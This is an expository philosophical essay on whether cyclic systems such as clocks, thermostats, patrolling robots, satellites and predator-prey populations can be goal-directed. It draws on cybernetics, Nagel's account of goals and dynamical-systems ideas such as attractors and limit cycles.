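# Can a system that only repeats itself have a goal? Cyclic behaviour and the definition of goal-directedness

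## Why does a cycle make trouble for the idea of a goal?

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends to bring about or maintain a particular result. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed, and a pendulum coming to rest is not. Both examples come from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, and hardly anyone would dispute either. Since the 1940s, biologists, engineers and philosophers have tried to explain the difference without appealing to minds or future causes. Perhaps the dominant answer, which Bedau calls the systems approach, is based on how a system behaves. A goal-directed system tends to maintain some state and returns to it when disturbed. A room with a thermostat is the classic simple case. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopaedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, accordingly defines goals as states of affairs that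 a system tries to achieve and maintain despite obstacles.

Many systems never settle into a single state. The hands of a clock, a planet orbiting its star, a traffic light and a robot patrolling a warehouse all repeat the same series of states. If a goal is a state that a system tends toward, it is hard to say which state would be a clock's goal.

### States, orbits and attractors

The *state* of a system is a full description of it at one moment, in terms of a chosen set of variables. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. Norton's primer *Dynamics* identifies a state with a choice of value for each variable. The choice of variables can determine whether the state repeats. A wind-up clock described only by the angles of its hands returns to the same state every twelve hours. If the description also includes the tension of the mainspring, the state does not repeat,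 because the spring is a little slacker each time the hands come round.

A *trajectory* is the path a system takes through its possible states over time. A cup of coffee, for example, follows a simple trajectory as it cools from 80 degrees to room temperature. A trajectory can also stay in a single state. A marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl is at a *fixed point*, a state it leaves only if something disturbs it.

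Other orbits form closed loops, called *periodic orbits*. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green follows one. *Notation and basic concepts*, a chapter of lecture notes, expresses this as x(t + T) = x(t) for some length of time T and every moment t, where x(t) is the state at time t.

Norton's simplest continuous example is a weight on a spring, sliding without friction. Its state consists of its distance x from the resting position and its velocity u. In suitable units, x changes at the rate u, and u changes at the rate −x. On a plot of u against x, the state travels clockwise round a circle forever. The weight passes its resting position twice per cycle, once in each direction, and these are different states because the velocities differ. Norton also notes that two trajectories cannot cross under smooth rules of this sort. A system that returns exactly to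 an earlier state under an unchanging rule must therefore keep repeating the same cycle.

An *attractor* is a set of states toward which a system moves from all nearby starting states. For a marble in a bowl with friction, the attractor is the resting state at the bottom. A pendulum balanced exactly upright is also at a fixed point, but the smallest nudge sends it away, so that fixed point is not an attractor. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at a given attractor. For the marble, the basin includes every position inside the rim, but none outside it, where the marble would fall to the floor. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), another set of lecture notes, defines this precisely: a starting state belongs to the basin if, for every neighbourhood of the attractor, however small, the system eventually enters it and stays.

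Norton notes that mathematicians have no agreed definition of an attractor. His own has three conditions: nearby trajectories tend toward the set, trajectories that start in the set remain there, and no smaller closed set inside it meets both requirements. The mathematician John Milnor replaces the first condition with a weaker one, that a randomly chosen starting point has a positive chance of ending up at the set, but he also requires every part of an attractor to play an essential role. An attractor may be a single state or a whole periodic orbit. A periodic orbit can't be reduced to one of its states, because a system that starts in that state leaves it.

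### Plasticity and persistence

The systems approach has two traditional tests for goal-directed behaviour, and the usual example for both is the water concentration of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. As Bedau describes it, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking or sweating moves the concentration away from 90%, both rates change so that together they bring it back.

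*Plasticity* is the capacity to reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes. The blood can return to 90% water from above or below, through a change in the kidneys or the muscles. *Persistence* is the capacity to correct course when something threatens to prevent the result, as a long drink or a hot afternoon does here. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the terms this form. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) treats the regulation of blood water as a textbook case, and Tugby (2024) finds it natural to say that a working kidney has the goal of moderating the blood's water content.

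Nagel defines both properties *with respect to a goal state*, so one has to propose a candidate goal state before running the test. This is easy with blood, since anyone who watches for long enough sees the concentration stay near one value and can propose that value.

Suppose the proposed goal of a clock is three o'clock. The hands reach three from any starting position, and if someone pushes them back an hour, they still reach it, only later. This looks like plasticity and superficially a little like persistence, though the clock doesn't adjust after the push and just keeps running. But every other position on the dial does equally well on both counts, so the tests give the same result for every state of the clock.

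### The argument

The difficulty can be set out in four steps.

1. A goal is the state toward which a system tends, and to which it returns after a disturbance.
2. A cyclic system leaves every state that it enters, and later comes back to each of them.
3. Nothing in the motion ranks one of these states above the others.
4. So no state is the goal of a cyclic system.

The claim about leaving and returning is close to a definition, though real cycles fit it only roughly. No planet returns to exactly the same state. Norton's example of a circle turned at each step by an irrational fraction of a full turn is an inexact cycle. No point ever returns to where it was, but its path comes arbitrarily close to every place on the circle. The argument still holds if "comes back to" means "comes back near".

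The claim about ranking is easier to attack, because cyclic systems often spend more time in some places than in others. But time spent in a place is poor evidence of heading for it. A weight on a spring moves slowest near full stretch and full compression, so snapshots would mostly catch it near those ends. This unevenness appears only when we look at position alone. In the full description, which includes velocity, the state goes round its circle at an even pace. Other cycles do slow down even in the full description. A comet on a long orbit, for example, spends most of its time far from the sun, but it leaves that region as surely as it leaves every other.

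A better objection is that the goal could be the centre of the cycle. Bedau observes that, on the systems approach, a system need not stay still at its goal. It can also oscillate around the goal or approach it ever more closely, and blood water does oscillate around 90%. The goal of the weight on the spring would then be the state of rest in the middle. But that state is not on the weight's orbit, because the weight passes through the middle *position* at top speed. Nor does the weight get any closer to that state, since the circle that its own state follows keeps the same radius. With friction, the circle would become a spiral that winds down to rest, but that is a different system, with an attracting fixed point. Blood resembles the system with friction, since it oscillates because new disturbances keep arriving and the organs correct each one. A clock hand has no central state at all,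 because its states are angles and the middle of the dial is not an angle.

The ranking claim leaves open a ranking that comes from something other than the motion. Suppose the warehouse robot's whole circuit exists so that it will pass the vault door once an hour. We couldn't learn this from its path, but we might learn it from its program or from the person who wrote the program. Nagel wanted a criterion based on behaviour alone, partly on the ground that nobody can observe the program inside an organism. Okasha objects that this confuses how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it goal-directed, and the objection seems right. The four steps therefore count most strongly against purely behavioural definitions. Someone who looks inside the system may find a reason to prefer one state of a cycle, or may find none.

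### The clock in 1943

An early version of the conclusion appears in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. The essay set out to classify behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, leaving aside the inner structure of the thing observed. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

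"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a goal. A goal is a *final condition* in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with some other object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A gun can serve a purpose, but one can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. A clock was made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour is not purposeful because "there is no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives".

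Rosenblueth and colleagues offer no argument beyond that clause, which depends on the word "final". A decent clock does keep a definite correlation in time with the rotation of the earth, but it fails their test because the correlation is never an end point that the hands reach. They also reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by an error, the difference between the present state and the final one. They do not apply this second criterion to the clock, but an ordinary clock that loses five minutes a day has no mechanism for detecting the loss.

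But some clocks do correct themselves. A clock that resets its hands to match a radio signal is reducing an error, even as the hands keep going round. Its goal, if it has one, is agreement with the signal, which it can maintain at every position on the dial. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry makes the general point with a heat-seeking missile. If the goal is a certain distance from a moving target, the missile must change constantly to maintain it. A cycle in one variable is therefore compatible with a fixed goal in another, and the 1943 verdict holds only for clocks that run open loop, without feedback.

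"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into the purposeful and the "purposeless (or random)". This awkwardly puts the plain clock in the same class as the roulette wheel, although the paper describes the clock as orderly. The paper concedes that each of its divisions singles out one interesting feature and leaves an amorphous remainder.

The phrase "final condition" drew criticism early. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, list among his targets their statement that a system may reach a final condition at all. How to classify a clock was also disputed. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program guides it to an end point, and he wanted to exclude merely automatic processes. According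 to Okasha, Nagel replied that this would also exclude things Mayr wanted to keep, such as the workings of a clock.

### Three ways to reply

One can accept the four steps and conclude that a cyclic system has no goal. This was the position taken in 1943, and it leaves the definition of a goal unchanged. But it applies to the patrolling robot as well as the clock, and a robot that finds its way round a blocked aisle to finish its circuit seems to have a goal.

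One could also say that the goal is the whole cycle, so that a goal can be a set of states instead of just one. The Principia Cybernetica Web entry already allows a goal to be a range of acceptable states, "similar to an attractor", with human body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees as its example. The change from one state to many is easy to miss because, in ordinary usage, a whole cycle can be called a state. Bedau, for example, counts the constant swinging of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium *state*, though strictly it is a closed series of many states. How well the proposal works depends on the cycle, because after a push some systems return to their original orbit and others stay on a new one.

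The remaining reply is that a goal need not consist of states at all. The robot's purpose is to patrol, and patrolling happens over time, so no set of snapshots amounts to it. The same encyclopaedia entry partly accommodates this view when it says that, more generally, a goal can be a gradient of preference over states. That removes the need for a single target, but a gradient still compares one state with another. Someone who thinks the goal is to keep going round will want to score the steps between states or the entire sequence.

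### Two things that "cycle" can mean

All of this concerns systems whose state repeats. The word "cycle" can also describe matter that travels round a loop, as in the water cycle. The state of such a system need not repeat or even change, because a state is defined as the values of some chosen variables.

In a garden fountain with two basins, a pump lifts water from the lower basin to the upper one, and the water spills back down. If the state is the amount of water in each basin, the fountain is at a fixed point once it has been running for a minute, because both amounts are constant even though the water keeps going round. If the state is the position and velocity of every drop, it changes all the time but does not return to an earlier value, because the drops mix and take a different route on each trip. The fountain has a *circulation*, which means that matter passes round a loop of stages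 while the amount at each stage may stay the same. It is not on a periodic orbit under either description.

Blood also circulates, and its water content stays near 90% throughout, so the favourite example of a state-like goal is a property of something that constantly moves in a loop. The heart that drives it contracts and relaxes in a rhythm that comes close to a periodic orbit. A single animal can thus contain both kinds of cycle, and the four-step argument applies to the heartbeat but not to the water content. The argument doesn't apply to the fountain either, because its water levels can serve as the single state that an ordinary definition requires. Whether keeping two basins full deserves to be called a goal is a separate question.

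## Must a system stay in its goal once it gets there?

The conclusion that clocks have no goals depends on the assumption that a goal is a state in which the system stays, and there is a good reason to assume this. A commuter passes a bakery and a bridge every morning, but an observer who knows nothing about her plans can still work out that her destination is the office, because that is where she stops. If passing through a place were enough to make it a goal, the bakery would also be one of her goals, and every point on a planet's orbit would be a goal of the planet.

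The idea that a system must stay in its goal also fits the way feedback works. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe negative feedback as the use of signals from the goal to hold back movements that would otherwise go past it. Once the error is zero, no further movement is needed. They treat oscillation as a failure of this process, so on this view a system that keeps passing back and forth through its goal is failing to reach it. In one example, a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, which produces a stronger signal to turn back. It then overshoots further in the other direction, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills.

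### Maintained for a while, or forever

Nagel's definition is the standard account of a maintained state. Suppose a system S has several parts, and their conditions together determine whether S is in a state G. If one part changes in a way that would by itself take S out of G, and other parts then change so as to keep S in G, and this happens for a whole range of such changes, S is directed toward G. (Nagel also required that the parts be able to vary independently, to exclude cases like the pendulum.) In the blood example, S is the animal, G is a water concentration near 90%, and the parts are the kidneys and the muscles. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts Nagel as an early and influential defender of the view that talk of goals can in principle be reduced to talk of mechanisms. The definition is appealing because it never mentions wanting or aiming.

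A running clock does not meet this definition with three o'clock as G, because its own movement takes it out of that state and nothing compensates by stopping it.

Nagel's definition requires S to stay in G only while the disturbances remain within some range. Kidneys eventually fail, but that doesn't cast doubt on what they were doing before. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, uses a stricter condition. The goals in his model are *macro-states*, each of which groups together many detailed states. For example, "the light is green" covers every arrangement of atoms in a traffic light showing green. Individuals in the model jump at random from one macro-state to another. Each has a goal, which may depend on its history and its environment's. Once an individual enters its goal, it stays there forever, and that macro-state remains its goal from then on.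 Butterfield therefore calls a goal-state an attractor.

He doesn't offer this as a general analysis of goals. He concedes that the model leaves out feedback, and that individuals who wander at random until they hit the goal shouldn't be called controlled. But his condition states the permanence view in its purest form, and one can prove what it implies for cycles.

1. Pick any state on a periodic orbit and suppose that it is the goal.
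2. The system enters that state once per cycle. By the condition, it must still be there one step later, and at every step after that.
3. But one step later the system is in the next state of the cycle, which is a different state.
4. So the chosen state is not the goal. The same reasoning applies to every other state on the orbit.

The result also holds for continuous motion. If a system that repeats itself exactly every T seconds stayed in one state from some moment on, it would always have been in that state, so it would be at a fixed point and not in a cycle.

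A cyclic system trivially meets this condition for any state outside its orbit. A clock, for example, never reaches thirteen o'clock, so it can never leave it. The condition therefore has to be paired with a requirement that the system reach its goal. Butterfield provides one by assuming that the random jumps are varied enough to hit the goal eventually.

The proof excludes as a goal any macro-state that covers only part of a cycle, such as "green" for a traffic light, because the system still enters and leaves it. It does not exclude a macro-state that covers the whole cycle, such as "showing some colour or other", because the system never leaves it.

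Whether a cyclic system can have a goal also depends on Butterfield's requirement that an attained goal remain the goal. He lets goals depend on history, so without this requirement a patrolling robot could have the north door as its goal until it arrives, and the south door after that. Each leg of the patrol would then have an ordinary goal. Butterfield calls the requirement natural, and it is natural in the model of evolution from which he developed it, where the environment never changes and the same traits are always favourable. It's less natural for the commuter, who reaches the office at nine and leaves at five.

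### Does a final condition have to last?

The 1943 essay refers to a *final* condition, which need not last. A torpedo reaches its final condition when it hits its target, but it doesn't remain in that condition because it explodes.

Taylor objected to the idea of a final condition and also questioned the "correlation" that is supposed to define one. He pointed out that the essay never explains this word, and took it to mean only that two things are somehow related to each other. He also thought it was hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

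A wind-up clock illustrates the difficulty. Its spring eventually runs down and the hands stop, perhaps at 4:17, so the clock reaches a final condition and stays in it. The hands even stand in a mutual relationship with the numerals on the dial. But nobody thinks the clock was trying to reach 4:17. We know that stopping there was not its goal because we know what people use clocks for, and we could not have learned this from the motion alone.

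Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, as quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, includes an example with an obvious final condition. A car follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and they ask what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inanimate goals, because an observer can see the car turn whenever the man turns, whoever or whatever is steering. But it doesn't support the requirement that a system stay in its goal, because the car has to reach the man only once, and the purpose of the chase doesn't depend on whether the car then stops or drives on.

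Taylor's own paraphrase of negative feedback doesn't require a final condition. He suggested that an object is under this kind of control when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This describes a thermostat well, since it opposes warming when the room is too warm and cooling when the room is too cool, and may never reach a steady state.

### A thermostat that never rests at 20 °C

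Tugby describes the thermostats in his home as arguably goal-directed, and they are among the most plausible examples of goal-directed machines. Suppose one switches the heater on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. The gap between the two settings stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds.

Suppose also that the room would cool to 10 °C if the heater stayed off, and warm to 30 °C if it stayed on. The temperature changes at a rate equal to the difference between the current temperature and the one it is heading towards, divided by five hours. At 20 °C that difference is 10 degrees in either direction, so the room warms or cools at 2 degrees per hour. Cooling from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C takes 5 × ln(10.5/9.5) hours, or about 30 minutes, and warming up again takes just as long. The room therefore completes a cycle about every hour, passing through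 20 °C once while cooling and once while warming, but never staying there.

The room's temperature could settle only at 10 °C, with the heater jammed off, or at 30 °C, with the heater jammed on. Defining a goal as a state that the system never leaves is clearly the wrong way round, because it implies that the working thermostat has no goal and that the one jammed off has the goal of keeping the room at 10 °C.

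One possible defence is that the cycling is an imperfection. A better thermostat, with a heater that could run at any power, would hold the room at exactly 20 °C, and perhaps this one has the same goal but achieves it only roughly. Its owner may well think of it this way. But we would then be identifying the goal by comparing the thermostat with a better machine, rather than by looking at where this system stays.

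A simpler fix is to treat the whole band from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C as the goal. The temperature enters the band from above or below and then stays there. If someone opens a window, it may fall to 17 °C, but it returns to the band after the window is closed. The permanence view therefore gives the right answer for thermostats if the goal can be a range and the system must stay in it unless something disturbs it, rather than forever. This second change brings the view closer to Nagel's version.

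### A robot with two places to be

The repair works less well for a machine that is meant to keep moving. Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A Dynamical System for Prioritizing and Coordinating Motivations*, designed a controller for robots that have to visit the same places repeatedly, as a night watchman does. They studied it mathematically and in simulation, treating the robot as a single point in an empty plane with two places to visit, A at (1, 0) and B at (−1, 0).

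The robot's velocity is a blend of two pulls:

x′ = −m_A(x − A) − m_B(x − B)

Here x is the robot's position, and m_A and m_B are its motivations to visit A and B. The two motivations and a third quantity, which represents indecision, always add up to 1. If m_A is 1 and m_B is 0, the robot heads straight for A and gets ever closer to it.

The robot switches goals because of two urgencies, one for each place. Each urgency follows, with a lag, half the squared distance between the robot and the place, so visiting A becomes less urgent as the robot approaches A and more urgent as it moves away. The urgencies drive the robot's motivations through equations borrowed from research on how honeybee swarms choose a nest site. Bees committed to one site wrestle with bees committed to another until those bees give up, and the robot's motivations suppress each other in a similar way. Reverdy and Koditschek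 modelled the robot on a foraging animal that goes back and forth between food and shelter as its needs change.

The design can fail at the midpoint between A and B, where both places are equally far away and equally urgent, so the two pulls cancel. Reverdy and Koditschek call this *deadlock*. Whether the robot gets stuck there depends mainly on the gain, the factor by which the controller multiplies the urgencies. At low gain, deadlock is an attracting fixed point, which means that the system settles into it from nearby states. When the gain rises past a critical value, deadlock becomes unstable and a small stable cycle appears around it, a change called a *Hopf bifurcation*. The stable cycle is a *limit cycle*, which means that the robot returns to it after a small disturbance.

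Reverdy and Koditschek prove that this happens in the idealised case where the urgencies have no lag, provided that the suppression between motivations is stronger than 6 on their scale. At their standard strength of 8, the critical value of ε, which is 1 divided by the gain, is the smaller solution of

ε² − ε + 1/12 = 0

This is about 0.092, so the robot begins to cycle at a gain of about 11. In simulations with a lag, the robot came to rest at a gain of 1.25 and a lag of 0.6, but settled into a steady oscillation at a gain of 2.5 and a lag of 0.3.

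They also prove that a cycle exists in the limit of infinite gain and zero lag. The corresponding theorem for finite settings, the only ones a real robot could have, depends on a conjecture that nearby paths converge on this limiting cycle. The evidence for the conjecture is only numerical, but it is encouraging, since a small displacement shrinks to about 48% of its size after one circuit.

Under the stay-forever condition, the broken machine is again the one that has a goal. At low gain, the robot drifts to the midpoint and stays there, so the midpoint qualifies as its goal. At high gain, the robot does what its designers built it to do, but no place qualifies as its goal because it never stays in one.

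Replacing the single place with a range, as for the thermostat, does not help much either, because the patrolling robot and the deadlocked robot, which is parked midway between A and B, both stay within the range. To distinguish patrolling from standing still, the target would have to include motivations and urgencies as well as positions, and contain only the combinations that occur on the cycle.

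It seems more natural to say that the robot has two goals and pursues them in turn. Each goal passes a version of the permanence test. For example, if the motivations were frozen with m_A at 1, the robot would approach A and never leave. But we can't define a goal as a state in which the system would stay if nothing else were competing for control, because this definition fails for the thermostat. If its heater were frozen in the "off" position, the room would settle at 10 °C, which is not the thermostat's goal.

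Reverdy and Koditschek describe the robot as navigating to each place in turn, but it may turn back long before it arrives. In the limiting case at strength 8, their equations have it turn back about 0.38 of the way from the midpoint to one of the places. By the time the two motivations are equal, it is already on its way back, at about 0.35. It still heads for A and then for B, though, and a system can have a goal that it never reaches. Tugby makes a similar point about functions: a knife that never cuts anything still has the function of cutting.

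### What has to be loosened

The definition must drop "forever" in any case, since even blood water stays at 90% only as long as the kidneys work. The other changes depend on the system. For the thermostat, the goal must be a range of states rather than a single state, but the definition can still require a modest form of permanence. The robot's goals can still be single places, but only if the definition allows a system to leave a goal, or turn back before reaching it, when something else becomes more urgent. If the robot's goal is the patrol itself, it can't be defined as either a single place or a range of places.

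None of this gives an ordinary clock a goal. The only range of positions its hands never leave is the whole dial, and when they move from three o'clock to four, it isn't because four o'clock has become more urgent. So the 1943 verdict still holds in a narrower sense, because no position of the hands is the clock's goal. If the clock has a goal, it must belong to the cycle as a whole.

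## Can the whole cycle be the goal?

If a clock's goal is its whole cycle, a goal can consist of many states. Several writers already allow this because they identify goals with attractors, and an attractor can be a periodic orbit. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, describe an agent as a list of actions, each of which turns one condition into another. In their example, V leads to W and then to G, while E leads to F and then to G. No action leads out of G, so G is an attractor, and they count it as one of the agent's goals. If something diverts the agent from E to W instead of F, the agent still reaches G.

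If we add two actions to the list, one from G to a new condition H and one from H back to G, the agent no longer stays in G, but it never leaves the pair of G and H. The same routes lead into the pair, and the same diversions make no difference to where the agent ends up. Heylighen and Beigi define attractors as states "or subsets of states", so the pair is a goal on their account.

Under both Norton's definition and the one in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, an attractor cannot contain a smaller attractor, so the goal can be no larger than the orbit.

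People who model movement treat rhythms and destinations in much the same way. *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference* (2020) describes a method in which limbs move as if pulled toward an attractor, which is a single point for a one-off movement and a limit cycle for a rhythmic one. Reverdy and Koditschek likewise call a limit cycle the natural way to encode their patrolling robot's recurring activity.

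### Two oscillators and the same push

Whether a cycle is an attractor depends on what happens after a disturbance, and two simple systems show the difference. Both move round a centre, with r as the distance from the centre and θ as the angle in radians. The first follows these rules:

r′ = r(1 − r²)

θ′ = 1

The angle increases at a steady rate, and a full turn takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. The distance r grows when it is below 1, shrinks when it is above 1 and stays the same when it equals 1. The circle of radius 1 is therefore a periodic orbit, and no other periodic orbit lies near it.

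The second system is Norton's weight on a spring without friction. Its circle keeps the same radius, so its rule for distance is r′ = 0.

Suppose that each system is going round at radius 1 and something pushes it out to 1.5. The equation for the first system has an exact solution, in which r₀ is the distance just after the push:

r² = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀² − 1)e^(−2t))

| Time since the push | First system | Frictionless oscillator |
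|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.005 | 1.5 |
| 6.28 (one full turn) | 1.000001 | 1.5 |

The first system also recovers from an inward push. From 0.5, it moves out to 0.84 after one unit of time and 0.97 after two. Its circle is a limit cycle whose basin of attraction is the whole plane except the exact centre, where the system stays put.

The frictionless oscillator has a *neutral cycle*, which is a periodic orbit closely surrounded by other periodic orbits. After the push, it repeats the circle of radius 1.5 just as it repeated the circle of radius 1 before. If the smaller circle had been its goal, we would have to say that it lost that goal at the first push.

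Until something disturbs them, the two systems trace the same circle at the same speed, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching. Repetition alone is therefore poor evidence that a cycle is a goal. To find out whether it is, an observer has to disturb the system or know its rules.

Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, suggest describing the difference more generally, in terms of entropy. A goal lowers entropy, they say, because it makes some states more probable than others. Suppose many copies of each system start evenly spread over the region between radius 0.5 and radius 1.5, which has an area of 6.28. After two units of time, the copies of the first system all lie in a thin ring with an area of about 0.20, while the copies of the frictionless oscillator still cover the original 6.28. So only the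 first system has a preference for certain states in their sense, although every copy of both is circling.

### Two verdicts on a satellite

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a similar definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An *optimizing system* tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and continues to do so despite disturbances. One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

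The target set must be smaller than the basin. Flint uses this requirement to exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not tend to bring spilt water back. The first of the two oscillators meets this requirement because its target is a thin circle and its basin is almost the whole plane. The hands of a clock, considered on their own, do not, because their target would have to be the whole dial, leaving no position outside it from which they could start.

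Flint's essay classifies satellites in two conflicting ways. In a worked example, Flint says that a satellite orbiting the Earth is not an optimizing system, because after a disturbance it follows a different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Later, when he translates his terms into those of dynamical systems theory, he describes a limit cycle as a system that "eventually stably loops through a sequence of states" in the target set, and gives a satellite in orbit as his example.

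The first verdict is right for an ideal orbit, where the only force is the gravity of a perfectly round Earth. Suppose a satellite circles at an altitude of 400 km, once every 92.6 minutes, and a short engine burst makes it 1% faster. It then climbs to about 680 km on the far side of the Earth and returns to 400 km, and each orbit takes about 95.4 minutes. Nothing pulls it back to its old path. The cycle is neutral because the new orbit solves the equations just as well as the old one.

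The word "stably" may explain the slip. An ideal orbit is stable in the weak sense that a small push puts the satellite on a nearby orbit. Flint contrasts this with billiard balls, whose paths soon diverge widely after a small push. But his definition needs a limit cycle that is stable in a stronger sense, where the system returns to the same cycle after a small push.

Widening the target set to include every orbit on which the satellite neither escapes nor hits the ground would not save the second verdict. The satellite would stay in the set after a small push, but, like the bottle cap, it would have no tendency to enter the set from outside.

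At 400 km, a real satellite meets enough air to slow it down, so without help it sinks until it falls out of orbit. If engines and a controller correct its altitude and speed, it may return to its planned orbit after a disturbance for as long as the fuel lasts. The later remark could be true of that satellite.

### Predators and prey

Cycles in animal populations show why it can be hard to know which kind of cycle one is looking at. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently proposed what is now the classical model of predators and prey. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators, each measured as a multiple of the level at which the two populations would balance. In the simplest version, the rules are:

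x′ = x(1 − y)

y′ = y(x − 1)

Prey increase when predators are scarce, and predators increase when prey are plentiful, so the two populations rise and fall in turn. Every such cycle is neutral. The quantity V = x − ln x + y − ln y stays constant, because its rate of change, (x − 1)(1 − y) + (y − 1)(x − 1), is always zero. Each orbit has its own value of V, so the populations can't drift from one orbit to another.

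Suppose the prey rise to 2 and fall to 0.41 in each cycle. At one of the peaks, somebody releases enough prey to raise the number to 3. From then on, the prey rise to 3 in every cycle and fall to 0.18 instead of 0.41.

Busseniers and colleagues say that negative feedback keeps a quantity at a certain level, and they give predators and prey as an example, since more predators means fewer prey, which then means fewer predators. The classical model has this feedback, but after a disturbance it doesn't restore the old cycle or bring the populations to rest. It keeps the average number of prey at 1, because the predators can return to their starting number over a complete cycle only if the prey average 1. But this average is the same on every orbit, however large the swings, so it is hardly evidence that the system has corrected a disturbance.

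Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur published a more realistic family of models in 1963. In their approach, the prey have a limited food supply and each predator can eat only so much. With convenient units and constants, one version is:

x′ = x(1 − x/K) − xy/(1 + x)

y′ = y(x/(1 + x) − 1/2)

Here K is the number of prey that the land could support without predators. Both populations settle at constant levels when K is between 1 and 3, and into a limit cycle when K is above 3. Releasing extra prey disrupts this cycle for a while, but the populations return to the same highs and lows as before.

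So the attractor view's answer for predator–prey cycles depends on the model. The classical model has no cycle that could be its goal, but the later one does if K is large enough. The classical model is less likely to describe real animals, because its neutral cycles depend on an exact balance. If the prey's food supply is even slightly limited and nothing else changes, the populations spiral in toward constant levels.

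### What an escapement does

A pendulum without a clock soon stops because of friction. In a clock, a mechanism called the *escapement* keeps it going. A spring or a falling weight turns a toothed wheel, and two arms connected to the pendulum take turns catching its teeth. As the pendulum swings, one arm moves out of the way and a tooth slides off it, giving the arm a small push. So the pendulum controls when the wheel can turn, and the wheel replaces the energy the pendulum loses.

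This arrangement also corrects the width of the swing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the escapement adds 1 unit of energy per swing and the pendulum loses 1% of its energy per swing. At 100 units, the gain equals the loss, so the width stays the same. If someone knocks the pendulum so that it swings 1.5 times as wide, its energy rises to 225 units, because energy goes up with the square of the width. The pendulum then loses 2.25 units on the next swing, while the escapement still adds only 1. If each swing takes a second, the width falls to about 1.21 times normal after 100 seconds and 1.03 times normal after five minutes. If the swing is too narrow, the pendulum gains more energy than it loses, and the swing widens.

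A spring-driven pendulum clock has two attractors, one in which it ticks and one in which it hangs still. If the pendulum starts too near the bottom, it doesn't swing far enough to release the wheel, which is why someone has to push a stopped clock to start it. Principia Cybernetica Web, which uses the spring-driven pendulum as its example of a limit cycle, is therefore slightly too strong in saying that different initial positions all lead to the same periodic motion. Flint says that a system "dies" when a disturbance takes it beyond the edge of its basin, which fairly describes what happens when somebody stops a clock with a finger.

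A system can also have several cyclic attractors. *When the goal is to generate a series of activities* (2019) includes simulations of a robot arm with one stationary target. With ordinary damping, the arm comes to rest in one of two postures, bent left or bent right. A different damping rule makes both postures unstable, and the arm then settles into a cycle that revisits them. Because the set-up is symmetric, there is more than one such cycle, and the starting values of the arm's internal variables can determine which one it follows. If the cycle is the goal, two identical arms with the same target may have different goals because they started differently. The same problem arises when the goal is a resting state, since the arm with ordinary damping has two possible resting postures.

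### Does a goal have to cost energy?

A marble in a bowl has an attractor too, and few people would say that it has a goal. *Defining optimization*, a research page on the concept, accepts that simple attractors represent optimizers, though it calls them "boring" and considers agents more interesting. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), Heylighen interprets a goal more narrowly, as a *far-from-equilibrium* attractor, which means roughly that the system needs a continuing supply of energy to stay there.

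Heylighen's stated reason for excluding the ball in the bowl is that its return to the bottom isn't "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness" (quoted in Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*). The earlier encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web gives a more informative explanation. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Busseniers and colleagues make the same contrast, and explicitly allow the goal to be "a stable pattern in time" instead of an end state.

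Physical limit cycles meet Heylighen's energy condition almost automatically. A clock pendulum can return from too wide a swing only by losing energy, and it can keep swinging afterwards only if something replaces the energy it continues to lose. The same is true of any mechanical system with a stable cycle. Neutral cycles are already excluded because they aren't attractors. Heylighen's condition therefore separates marbles from clocks, but it doesn't distinguish among physical limit cycles.

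Heylighen's group, CLEA, also requires that a system be able to survive a wide range of disturbances before it counts as effectively goal-directed. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a description of the group's research project, discusses convection cells, the circular flows that appear in a liquid heated from below. These need a constant supply of heat, and a small reduction in the temperature difference may be enough to destroy them, so CLEA doesn't count them as effectively goal-directed.

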